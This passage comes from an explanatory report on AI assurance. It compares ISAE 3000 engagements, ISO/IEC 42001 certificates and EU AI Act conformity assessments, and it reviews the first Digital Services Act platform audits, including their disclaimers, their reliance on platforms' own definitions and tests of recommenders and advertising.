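The situation in the United States is similar. Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the AICPA's board plans to update its core attestation standards in response to growing demand for assurance in new areas such as sustainability, for which it has already published a draft standard. AI appears in the plan only as a technology that auditors use. The board has not announced any rules for AI engagements, but the update could still affect them because they rely on the core standards.

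The best argument for a separate standard is that current practice is inconsistent. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Fewer than 5% of the documents it covers refer to an established standard or certification, and over half don't specify a role for the auditor. The review concludes that these audits are closer to evaluations. Its figures describe published documents, many of them proposals, so accountancy firms may do better in practice. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) finds a similar shortage of agreed metrics, procedures, certifications and training.

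The same term can mean different things under different standards. In a SOC 2 report, "Type 1" means that the auditor examined the design of controls on one date, while a "Type 1" audit in the Maltese scheme assesses whether the system functions correctly. A buyer who knows only the American meaning could misread a Maltese report. A common standard could define such terms and require every report to identify the version and configuration that the auditor tested.

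A standard might also protect careful auditors from losing clients to more lenient competitors, a problem that Lam and colleagues see under New York's hiring law. An international standard would do this only if a law or a large group of customers required every firm to follow the same strict independence rules. Firms can already avoid ISAE 3000's independence rules by not claiming to follow the standard.

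The main argument against a separate standard is that it would govern how auditors plan, collect evidence and report, when what they lack is agreed criteria for what they measure. Suppose two auditors test the same chatbot with the same 1,000 harmful prompts, and each prompt has a 1% chance of getting a dangerous answer on each try. The first auditor enters each prompt once and reports a failure rate of about 1%. The second enters each prompt five times, counts it as failed if any of the five answers is dangerous, and reports about 4.9%. Both did the work properly, but their results differ because nobody has specified how to measure the failure rate.

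In financial reporting, the International Financial Reporting Standards determine how a company calculates its profit, and the IAASB's standards determine how an auditor checks the result. Lam and colleagues attribute the International Financial Reporting Standards to the IAASB, but the International Accounting Standards Board writes them. AI assurance can use ISAE 3000 for the checking, but it has very little that sets out how to measure what is being checked. The IAASB is not the obvious body to write standards for that measurement, because accountants have no special knowledge of how to measure whether a chatbot is dangerous.

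Germany's standard, IDW PS 861, covers both how to audit an AI system and the criteria to audit it against. It gives auditors a sensible list of things to examine, but lets the company set the level of performance its system must meet. The IDW could hardly have set one level for everything from invoice readers to medical software. More precise criteria would have to be specific to a use, such as credit scoring or hiring, and one international standard for all AI could not contain them all.

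Another problem is that standards take years to write. The IAASB plans to propose revisions to two existing auditing standards, on matters such as inventory and confirmations from third parties, in 2026 and to finalize them in early 2028. A new standard for AI would probably take at least as long, and auditors would then need time to prepare for it. AI developers would release many new models in the meantime. A general text can last, as PS 861 has. Auditors were still using its 2023 version as their reference in 2026, but only because it contains so little about any particular technology.

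Even a finished standard would not automatically apply in every country. Lumsdon-Taylor reports that the FRC did not adopt four of the IAASB's subject-specific standards, including the one on greenhouse gas statements, although British auditors may use them voluntarily. Some countries could also decline to adopt an AI standard, which would undermine the main reason for having one.

The case for shared criteria is much stronger than the case for a new assurance standard. The gaps in ISAE 3000 that concern the auditor's own work are fairly narrow: how to deal with answers that vary, check an AI grader, and describe the version tested. The IAASB could cover these in a short guide, as it is already doing for auditors' AI tools. Meanwhile, bodies with expertise in lending, medicine or AI safety could write the criteria for their own fields.

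This could change if more laws require assurance over AI, as some US states are beginning to do for frontier developers. The IAASB wrote ISSA 5000 after companies had detailed frameworks for sustainability reporting and the EU had made assurance on those reports compulsory. By then, auditors had criteria to use and thousands of prospective engagements, both of which AI assurance still lacks.

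## What do ISO certificates and EU conformity assessments establish?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside certifier examined how a company manages its AI work and found that it met the standard. In an EU declaration of conformity, a company states that its system complies with the AI Act and accepts legal responsibility for that statement. For most high-risk uses, the EU doesn't require an outsider to check the declaration. Both documents come from quality control and product safety rather than accountancy, and a buyer can learn little from either about how well a model works.

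### Choosing the controls

An AI management system is an organisation's set of policies, objectives and processes for providing, developing or using AI. This is roughly the definition in ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the standard for certifiers.

Suppose the company that sells the hiring tool wants a certificate. It first decides which products and offices the management system will cover. It then assesses the risks, including how its tool could affect applicants, and chooses controls to deal with them. If it worries that the tool will shortlist too few women, it might test every new version for this, record where its training data came from and tell employers about known weaknesses.

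The company then compares its choices with a list of 38 controls in an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 to check that it hasn't missed any it needs. It may leave out a control or add its own, but it has to justify its choices in a document called the *statement of applicability*. A company that buys nothing from outside suppliers, for instance, could leave out the controls on suppliers.

Like NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. An employer would need the statement of applicability and the test results behind it to tell a strict company from a lax one, but companies don't have to publish either.

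### The audit and the three-year cycle

The certifier's first audit has two stages, under the general rules for certifying management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1). In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether they follow the procedures and whether the procedures work. The company must correct a major failure before it gets the certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to fix it.

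Suppose the hiring company updated its tool 12 times last year and skipped the bias test twice. If the auditor asks for the test records of three randomly chosen updates, there is a 55% chance of missing both skipped tests. An ISAE 3000 auditor could also miss them, but would have to set a materiality threshold and report the level of assurance, neither of which appears in a certificate.

A certificate normally lasts three years. If the certifier issues one in March 2027, it must return for a surveillance visit by March 2028 and again in 2029, then carry out a fuller audit before the certificate expires in March 2030. Surveillance visits are shorter and don't have to cover the whole management system. A company that updates its tool monthly would release 36 versions in that time, and the certifier would see the records of only a few.

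### What a certificate shows about a model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A customer can infer from the certificate that a certifier found working procedures for managing AI risks in the parts of the company it covers, but not that a particular model rarely invents facts or reliably refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic has since released several generations of models, and a management-system certificate can stay valid through all of them because it doesn't depend on any one model.

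The procedures are useful to know because a company that tests every version before release will probably catch more faults than one that doesn't. The certificate's scope also matters, since a developer could get a certificate for the team behind its business products and leave out its research models.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products, so the hiring company can't put a certification mark on the tool.

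### The rules for certifiers

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001. The newer standard adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers.

Each auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience with AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. The team as a whole must understand the client's industry and its kind of AI. An auditor with one year of AI experience can probably tell whether a company ran the tests it promised, but may not be able to judge whether they were the right tests. Lead auditors need experience of three earlier audits, and until the end of 2027 these can be information security audits.

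A compulsory annex sets rules for how long the audit must take, and another annex gives worked examples. Certifiers compete on price, and the easiest way to lower the price is to spend fewer days on the audit. The certifier also can't do preliminary work for a client that would justify a shorter audit. But a period long enough to examine a management system is still short for examining models. If an audit took ten days and the company had 20 AI systems, the auditor would have at most half a day for each.

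A certifier can't advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It can't do their internal audits either, even under another name. These bans are stricter than Part 4B of the accountants' ethics code. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier an incentive to be lenient.

Before the audit, the client must tell the certifier about any relevant information it can't share, which might include source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't do an adequate audit without that information, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access. Otherwise, the client may get a certificate without ever showing the auditor its code.

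A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks certifiers by examining their staff and procedures, watching them carry out audits and returning regularly. It can use ISO/IEC 42006 as its criteria. Certifiers can issue certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark and confirm that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, since a certifier might be accredited only for information security.

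### Can certification reach the AI system itself?

Compact criticizes ISO/IEC 42006 as too narrow because it doesn't cover assurance of individual AI systems and isn't aligned with ISAE 3000 or SOC 2. It concludes that the two ISO standards alone can't provide the assurance that the EU AI Act requires.

In partial reply, the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 says that a management-system certificate can form part of a separate product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065. The product certifier can then reuse the certificate to avoid repeating work. On this view, ISO/IEC 42006 is narrow because testing the product is another certifier's job. Auditors under ISO/IEC 42006 must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed, so when an incident is known, they can work back from the model's behavior to its cause.

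Product schemes are beginning to appear. Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that the British Standards Institution (BSI), a certifier that shares its initials with the German security agency, launched schemes in October for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks. A performance scheme could answer much of the criticism, but only if buyers can find out what the certifier tested and what counted as a pass.

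An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't prove that a company complies with the AI Act, as Compact points out. But Compact also mentions a required level of assurance, which is misleading. For high-risk systems, the Act requires a conformity assessment, which the company can often carry out itself, rather than an assurance engagement.

### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling the system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment. In some cases the assessment must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

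| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric uses, such as recognizing faces in a crowd | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

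According to a recital to the original Act, it was appropriate to limit the role of product certifiers at first because they had little experience with the risks of the listed uses. Under the text published on Springlex, the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

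Self-assessment isn't an assurance engagement, because the responsible party and the assessor are the same company. A national authority can demand the company's documents and order it to correct or withdraw the system, but this happens after people have started using it.

### The technical file

The provider has to write a technical file that shows how the system meets the Act's requirements. For the hiring tool, it would include:

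- the tool's purpose, its version and the instructions for employers
- how the company designed and trained it, and where the data came from
- how accurate it is, including for particular groups of people, and how the company measured possible discrimination
- dated and signed test reports
- the risks, the arrangements for human oversight and the security measures
- changes the company has already planned
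- the plan for monitoring the tool after its release

In a self-assessment, the company examines the file to see whether the tool complies. It also checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and that it developed the tool as the file describes. It then signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the file for ten years.

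The file could contain nearly everything an ISAE 3000 auditor would want about the tool's design and testing. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no maximum gap between groups, so the company decides what is good enough.

When a notified body takes part under the Act's own procedure, it reviews the file and the quality management system. It can examine the training and test data, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. It can also ask for access to the trained model, but only as a last resort. This review is much closer to an assurance auditor's work. The resulting certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use.

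Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, smaller companies may now use a simplified form for the technical file, and notified bodies must accept the form. This reduces paperwork but could leave an assessor with less to check, depending on what the Commission leaves out of the form.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change not planned for in the first assessment that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This requirement is a legal version of the expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues proposed for audit findings.

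For the hiring tool:

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The company retrains the model every month, as the file describes | No, because it planned the change |
| It replaces the model with one that is less accurate for older applicants | Yes, if it didn't plan the change and this affects compliance |
| It starts using the tool to decide whom to dismiss | Yes, because the purpose has changed |
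| It changes the color of the buttons | No |

The rule lets a system that learns from new data stay on the market without constant reassessment, but it also gives the provider a reason to describe its planned changes as broadly as possible. A file that allowed for "periodic improvements to the model" might seem to cover almost anything. A careful assessor would therefore insist on limits, such as a minimum accuracy for each group after retraining, but when the provider assesses itself, there may be no one to insist on them.

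A customer that changes a system's purpose can also become its provider. For example, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants has to do the conformity assessment. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored this restriction would have to assess a model with little information about how it works.

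### The position in late 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July in a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The stated reasons include delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes in the text of the Act. Because of the postponement, a company that sells a hiring tool in December 2026 doesn't yet need a declaration of conformity.

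Some tools won't need a conformity assessment even after December 2027. If a company has lawfully sold at least one copy before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model to private employers without one until it significantly changes the design. AI products change so often that most may not keep this exemption for long. But it gives companies a reason to release products just before the deadline, and then to put off improvements or describe them as minor.

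If a system meets a European **harmonised standard** that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so certification to it doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

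The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how a company works. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took effect on 14 October. The hiring company could now earn a presumption that its quality management complies, but not that its tool is accurate or that people can properly oversee it.

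The standards for other requirements were still in development in October. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging went out for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, in January 2027, and its logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, is due on 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace, and without further delays, companies would have the logging standard by early September, three months before the rules apply.

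In late November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more transparent about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request matters because the standards will in practice determine much of what the Act's vague requirements mean.

**Notified bodies** will have more work if the standards are late, because providers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they have standards or common specifications to apply. Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following standards, but manufacturers can now use that option only if they also apply standards or specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI.

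There may not be enough notified bodies. In August 2025, Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. To speed up designation, the Omnibus lets bodies apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law. It also lets existing product assessors examine high-risk AI if an authority has already checked their competence for it, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

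According to a recital, this shortcut lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. The article itself sets only a deadline for assessors to submit applications, so they may be able to continue while they wait for a decision. A manufacturer of AI medical devices would want to settle this with its notified body well before 2028.

### Three documents about one hiring tool

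Suppose an employer in 2028 receives three documents about the same tool. One of them, an ISAE 3000 report, gives reasonable assurance on the company's claim about shortlisting rates.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EU declaration of conformity | ISAE 3000 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object examined | How the company manages its AI work | The tool and the company's quality management, checked against the Act | The claim about shortlisting rates from January to June |
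| Evidence | Interviews and a sample of records, seen by an outside certifier | The technical file, seen by the company's own staff | Raw logs, recalculated by an outside auditor |
| Conclusion | The management system meets the standard | The company declares that the tool complies with the law | The claim is free of material error |
| Publicity | The certifier confirms on request that the certificate is valid; the audit report is private | The declaration is in a public EU database; the technical file is private | The company and auditor decide |
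| Duration | Three years, with surveillance visits | No fixed end, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment | Covers only the six months |
| Liability | The certifier answers for how it did the certification, not for the tool | The company is responsible and risks fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The company answers for its claim and the auditor for the audit; whether employers can sue the auditor depends on national law and the terms |

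In the first section, the company's figures left out one customer. The certifier would probably not have noticed the omission. It might have checked that the company had a procedure for measuring the gap and that someone had approved the result. The company could have made the same mistake in its technical file and then signed the declaration in good faith. Only the ISAE 3000 auditor had to compare the figures with complete records.

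The declaration has a different advantage, which is legal force. An authority that decides the tool breaks the Act can take it off the market, whereas an ISAE 3000 auditor can't order the company to fix a large gap. The certifier's power is weaker than the authority's. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops following its procedures.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. A note to the requirement excludes product liability, so an applicant whom a client's AI tool wrongly rejects shouldn't expect compensation from the certifier.

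A company could also use the three documents together. An ISAE 3000 auditor could treat the certificate as some evidence about the company's controls, then test the accuracy and bias figures in the technical file against the raw data. This would give the employer an independent check of figures that the company otherwise verifies itself. The Act doesn't require this for hiring tools, so employers who want it will have to ask for it in their contracts.

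## What did the EU's mandatory platform audits verify?

The EU's AI Act lets most companies assess their own high-risk systems, but its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms, such as YouTube, TikTok and Amazon's store, to undergo an independent audit every year and publish the report. The auditor must give reasonable assurance. Because these platforms use algorithms to recommend videos, remove posts and choose advertisements, the reports are probably the largest public test so far of assurance over automated systems.

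The auditors verified a lot about the platforms' procedures and paperwork, and found errors in their published figures. They verified much less about how the algorithms behave or whether the platforms' measures against harm are effective.

### What the law requires

Article 37 of the DSA requires audits of platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". The company chooses and pays its auditor, within limits that Zornetta (2026) describes in *Beyond Self-Reporting*. The auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

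*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The company must give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, test environments, staff and premises, and to those of its contractors. It must not influence the auditor's methods or samples. Supplying a test environment that differs from the real service can count as a misstatement.

The auditor gives each duty in the law a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who can't reach any of these with reasonable assurance must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so readers learn very little from the overall opinion. If a platform had 80 duties and an independent 99% chance of meeting each one, it would get a negative overall opinion 55% of the time.

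Under the EU's rules, the auditor must always test the company's internal controls and analyze information about each duty, including information about any algorithm involved. But the auditor has to test the algorithm itself only if there are "reasonable doubts" or the auditor considers a test necessary. Suppose a video platform has to let users switch off recommendations based on their past behavior. An auditor without doubts could read the documentation, inspect the code and confirm that the switch exists, without opening an account to see what changes when someone uses it.

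Nothing stops an auditor from doing more. The regulation's recitals mention simulated environments, automated data collection from the live service and adversarial testing.

### The first 19 audits

The first 19 audit reports came out in late 2024. Zornetta attributes nine to EY, four to Deloitte, three to KPMG and one each to FTI Consulting and Holistic AI. Those add up to 18, and the list of EY's clients suggests that EY also did the remaining one. The three big accountancy firms used ISAE 3000. FTI, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia, did not, and neither clearly explained what it used instead.

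These are Zornetta's counts for some of the services:

| Service | Auditor | Complied | Partly complied | Did not comply | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | FTI | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| YouTube | EY | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| TikTok | KPMG | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| AliExpress | KPMG | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | 46 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
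| Booking.com | Deloitte | 33 | 0 | 17 | 30 |

Across all 19 services, auditors gave 1,305 verdicts. They found that the service complied in 81% of them, partly complied in 7% and failed to comply in 3%, and they reached no conclusion in 8%.

The true failure rate was probably higher than Zornetta's counts, which show a failure at only eight of the 19 services. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 11% of the first-round conclusions are negative and 84% of the services have a negative overall opinion. One likely reason for the difference is that "partly complied" is not one of the regulation's three conclusions, so Zornetta's column for it may include some negative ones. Zornetta's totals also omit a failure at Zalando, an online fashion store, that appears in the detailed findings.

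The results also varied by auditor. Excluding duties under investigation, auditors failed to reach a conclusion 57 times, including 55 times at Deloitte's four clients and never at EY's or KPMG's. Deloitte's clients may have kept worse records, or Deloitte may have demanded better evidence. It isn't clear which, so ranking the platforms by these numbers would be a mistake.

### Errors in the platforms' own figures

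The audits were most useful on transparency reports, in which platforms publish figures about the content they remove and the complaints they receive. The auditor has to check these for material errors and omissions. According to Zornetta, only 12 of the 19 services fully met the basic reporting duty. The problems included:

- Zalando's auditors applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from the ones it had published.
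- Booking.com misreported how many orders it had received from national authorities about illegal or unsafe products. It also left out the accuracy of its moderation in five official EU languages.
- LinkedIn had no documented list of the steps and systems behind its figures, so Deloitte could not verify them.
- X left out the error rates of its automated moderation.

Platforms must also send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to the Commission's public database. YouTube missed its own four-day target for 14% of its statements. A software bug stopped Apple's App Store from sending some of its statements in September and October 2023.

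These are ordinary, useful assurance findings. The law specifies what a platform must publish, and the auditor can check what was published against the platform's records. Without the audit, a reader of Zalando's report could not have known that the numbers were wrong.

Few auditors compared a platform's transparency report with its entries in the public database. X reported 19,828 automated actions against content that broke its terms of service, yet the database contained no statements in which X said it had used automation. X's auditor, FTI, still found that X had met its duty to submit statements. FTI seems to have checked that X was submitting them, but not whether they matched what X had reported elsewhere. Both sources were public, so the comparison needed no special access.

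### No conclusion on duties under investigation

EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including those to protect minors, assess systemic risks and handle complaints, because the Commission was investigating Facebook's compliance with them. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, quotes EY's explanation that the investigations might "present potentially significant contrary evidence". EY also reported that Facebook's owner, Meta, had "cooperated fully" with its requests.

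This was a common policy. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces it to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors following the policy reached no conclusion on 53 duties at Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress.

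Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip auditing a duty because it is under investigation. The delegated regulation partly supports the auditors, because it allows for cases in which they can't reach a conclusion. But it also calls for more testing when outside signs of trouble give grounds for doubt, and an open investigation seems to be a strong sign.

The auditors' argument would also prevent any auditor from ever giving an opinion, since a regulator, a journalist or a former employee might always have contrary evidence. An auditor could instead state what the available evidence supports and mention the investigation. Because the auditors issued disclaimers, the public got no independent opinion on the duties that worried the Commission most.

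### The platform's own definitions

Many duties in the DSA use undefined words such as "timely" and "frequently", which have to be turned into criteria for an audit. Meta did this for EY's audit of Facebook. Under their contract, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made "defining ambiguous terms" Meta's responsibility. Holznagel found no place in the report where EY interpreted the law itself or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

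For example, platforms must suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content. Facebook's definition of "frequently" started at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. For certain decisions about complaints, it defined "timely" as within 72 hours. An auditor can check whether Facebook kept to these limits, but this doesn't show whether seven violations is a reasonable reading of the law.

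The regulation is part of the problem because it requires auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If an auditor finds that the platform met a benchmark but has reservations about the benchmark, the conclusion is "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance. Holznagel thinks the benchmark requirement was only meant to settle questions of measurement, and that the auditor must still decide what the law means.

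According to Zornetta, when the Commission consulted on the rules, the big audit firms objected that letting auditors define the criteria would make platforms harder to compare and could undermine the auditors' independence. At least one respondent asked for limited assurance instead of reasonable assurance. The Commission kept the criteria open to allow flexibility.

The firms were right about comparability. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked eight platforms on their duty to let influencers declare that a post is advertising. All eight passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and checked it with different degrees of rigor.

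Despite this objection, the firms accepted the work and signed opinions with reasonable assurance, which under ISAE 3000 meant treating the criteria as suitable. The DSA obliges platforms to buy an audit, but each firm was free to decline the work.

### No assurance on the algorithms

In its report on YouTube, as quoted by Holznagel, EY declined to give any "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the service's algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok, Deloitte's on LinkedIn and other EY reports contain similar statements. EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce the biases of the people who wrote them. Holznagel calls the statement a white flag, because suspecting that an algorithm doesn't work as intended is a reason to examine it.

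EY did look at the algorithms where it thought a particular duty required it, and the statement may only be meant to stop readers from treating a positive conclusion on that duty as approval of the whole system. That would be a sensible limit on the report's scope.

But it doesn't work for duties that concern the algorithm's behavior. For instance, a large platform has to offer at least one version of its recommender system (the algorithm that picks what users see) that doesn't rely on profiling them. To check this, an auditor has to know how that version operates. When EY gives a positive conclusion on the duty but no assurance on how the algorithm operates, readers can't be sure what EY has confirmed.

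EY confirmed that the main factors in YouTube's recommender code and documentation matched the ones YouTube disclosed to users. But a platform's account of its algorithm can be wrong in practice, and an auditor who only compared documents might not notice. For example, researchers found that TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

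### Auditing a risk assessment

The DSA also requires very large services to carry out a yearly assessment of the systemic risks they create, such as threats to elections, public health and children, and to reduce those risks. When auditing that work, the auditor must judge under the delegated regulation whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", including by comparing the risks before and after the platform introduced the measures.

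The EU asked for reasonable assurance on the kind of judgement that is hardest to assure in any impact assessment. Most auditors responded by checking the process. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mainly checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a measure. For example, EY inspected YouTube's system for scoring the likelihood and severity of risks, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned the scores.

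The platforms must also assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this. None said that a platform should have assessed a particular feature, which would have required the auditor to decide what counts as critical.

Most of the audit conclusions on systemic risk were positive, with or without comments. Given how the auditors reached these conclusions, they show that the platforms had a risk assessment process, but they are weak evidence that the platforms had found the right risks and weaker evidence that the mitigation measures worked.

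### FTI's audit of X

FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor could do more under the same rules. FTI gave its conclusions even though the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, partly over systemic risk. It was the only first-round auditor to issue negative conclusions on the risk duties, and wrote that it had seen no evidence of assessments conducted "in a robust and effective way".

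One reason was that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. It claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but never gave it to the auditor. X also leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. It had counted this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI expected it to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risk. Elsewhere, FTI used readability tests as a measurable criterion for whether X's terms and conditions were in "plain" and "intelligible" language.

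FTI was more willing than its competitors to reach a conclusion, but not necessarily right. It missed the mismatch between X's transparency report and the public database. It also found that X gave researchers proper access to public data, which contradicted the Commission's preliminary findings. The big firms therefore have some reason to fear contradicting the Commission, although a conflicting opinion may still help a regulator if the auditor explains the evidence.

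X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. The law allows this if the platform gives its reasons in a follow-up report, and X cited the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. Albert found that only one other service, AliExpress, changed auditors that year. X may have had other reasons for the switch, but it clearly illustrates why critics worry about companies choosing their own auditors.

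### How auditors tested recommenders and advertising

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), a study for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, compared how auditors checked the same rules at different platforms. It examined four first-round reports: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok.

| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
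|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the recommender works | EY compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings | EY checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | KPMG could not get enough evidence on all the changes to the recommender during the audited period |
| No advertising based on profiling minors | EY said it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure | EY accepted the age that users had stated; Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors | KPMG gave no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors, which was under investigation |
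| No advertising targeted by sensitive data, such as health or religion | Advertisers could choose only from an approved list of targeting options | Advertisers were responsible by contract for the data they used | KPMG tested that the system blocked forbidden keywords |

The tests in the first row checked different things. EY's test on YouTube shows that the settings had some effect at least once, but not how large the effect was or whether it lasted. On Facebook, a button that did nothing could have passed the test that EY described.

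None of the three tests in the last row would detect indirect targeting. An advertiser that wants to reach people with diabetes can't select "diabetes", but it might select people interested in sugar-free recipes and blood glucose monitors. Keyword filters and approved lists can limit this, but someone has to look at who receives the advertisements to find out whether it still happens.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence tended to reach worse conclusions about the platform than auditors who made confident claims with little support. KPMG's caution about TikTok is more informative than an unexplained claim of accuracy, yet a reader who compares only the conclusions would think YouTube had done better. The study covers two audit firms and four reports, so it can't separate the firms' habits from real differences between the platforms.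 The researchers also had only the public versions of the reports, which may leave out technical work.

They blame part of the problem on ISAE 3000, which they see as designed for checks at a single point in time. That criticism seems too harsh. An ISAE 3000 engagement can cover many months, as these audits did, and auditors can repeat a test every month, though the reports suggest they often didn't.

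### Testing with simulated users

As a remedy, Solarova and colleagues propose more "algorithmic auditing", in which software or paid testers pose as users and record what the platform shows them. The auditor chooses a question, creates accounts with suitable ages and interests, runs them on the service for days or weeks, and measures the results.

For the rule on advertising to minors, they suggest creating two groups of accounts with the same interests, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. Each account would watch videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor would then count the advertisements related to each account's interests. If the minors' accounts did not receive significantly fewer of these than the adults' accounts, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

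The method is promising, but that decision rule could clear a platform that profiles minors or accuse one that doesn't. Suppose 10% of advertisements would match an account's interests by chance. If 40% of the adults' advertisements match and 20% of the minors' do, a large sample would show a statistically significant difference, and the auditor would clear the platform even though it is probably profiling the minors too. Now suppose the minors' matches are at the 10% expected by chance, the adults' are at 20%, and the auditor sees only 50 advertisements per group. The difference would not be statistically significant, so the auditor would wrongly accuse the platform.

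A better comparison would be between minors. All the accounts could claim to be 15, with half spending three weeks on gaming videos and the other half on beauty videos. Both halves would then watch the same neutral videos, because a platform can place a gaming advertisement next to a gaming video without profiling anyone. If the gaming accounts then saw clearly more gaming advertisements than the beauty accounts, the platform must have used their history. Even this test would not show whether the platform profiles children who lie about their age.

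Solarova and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Each platform needs its own software, simulated users behave less naturally than real ones, and earlier studies have been hard to replicate. The method also can't check a platform's governance or record-keeping. It would work best alongside the existing audits, and auditors could start using it without a change in the law because the regulation already allows adversarial tests and simulated environments.

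### What changed in 2025 and 2026

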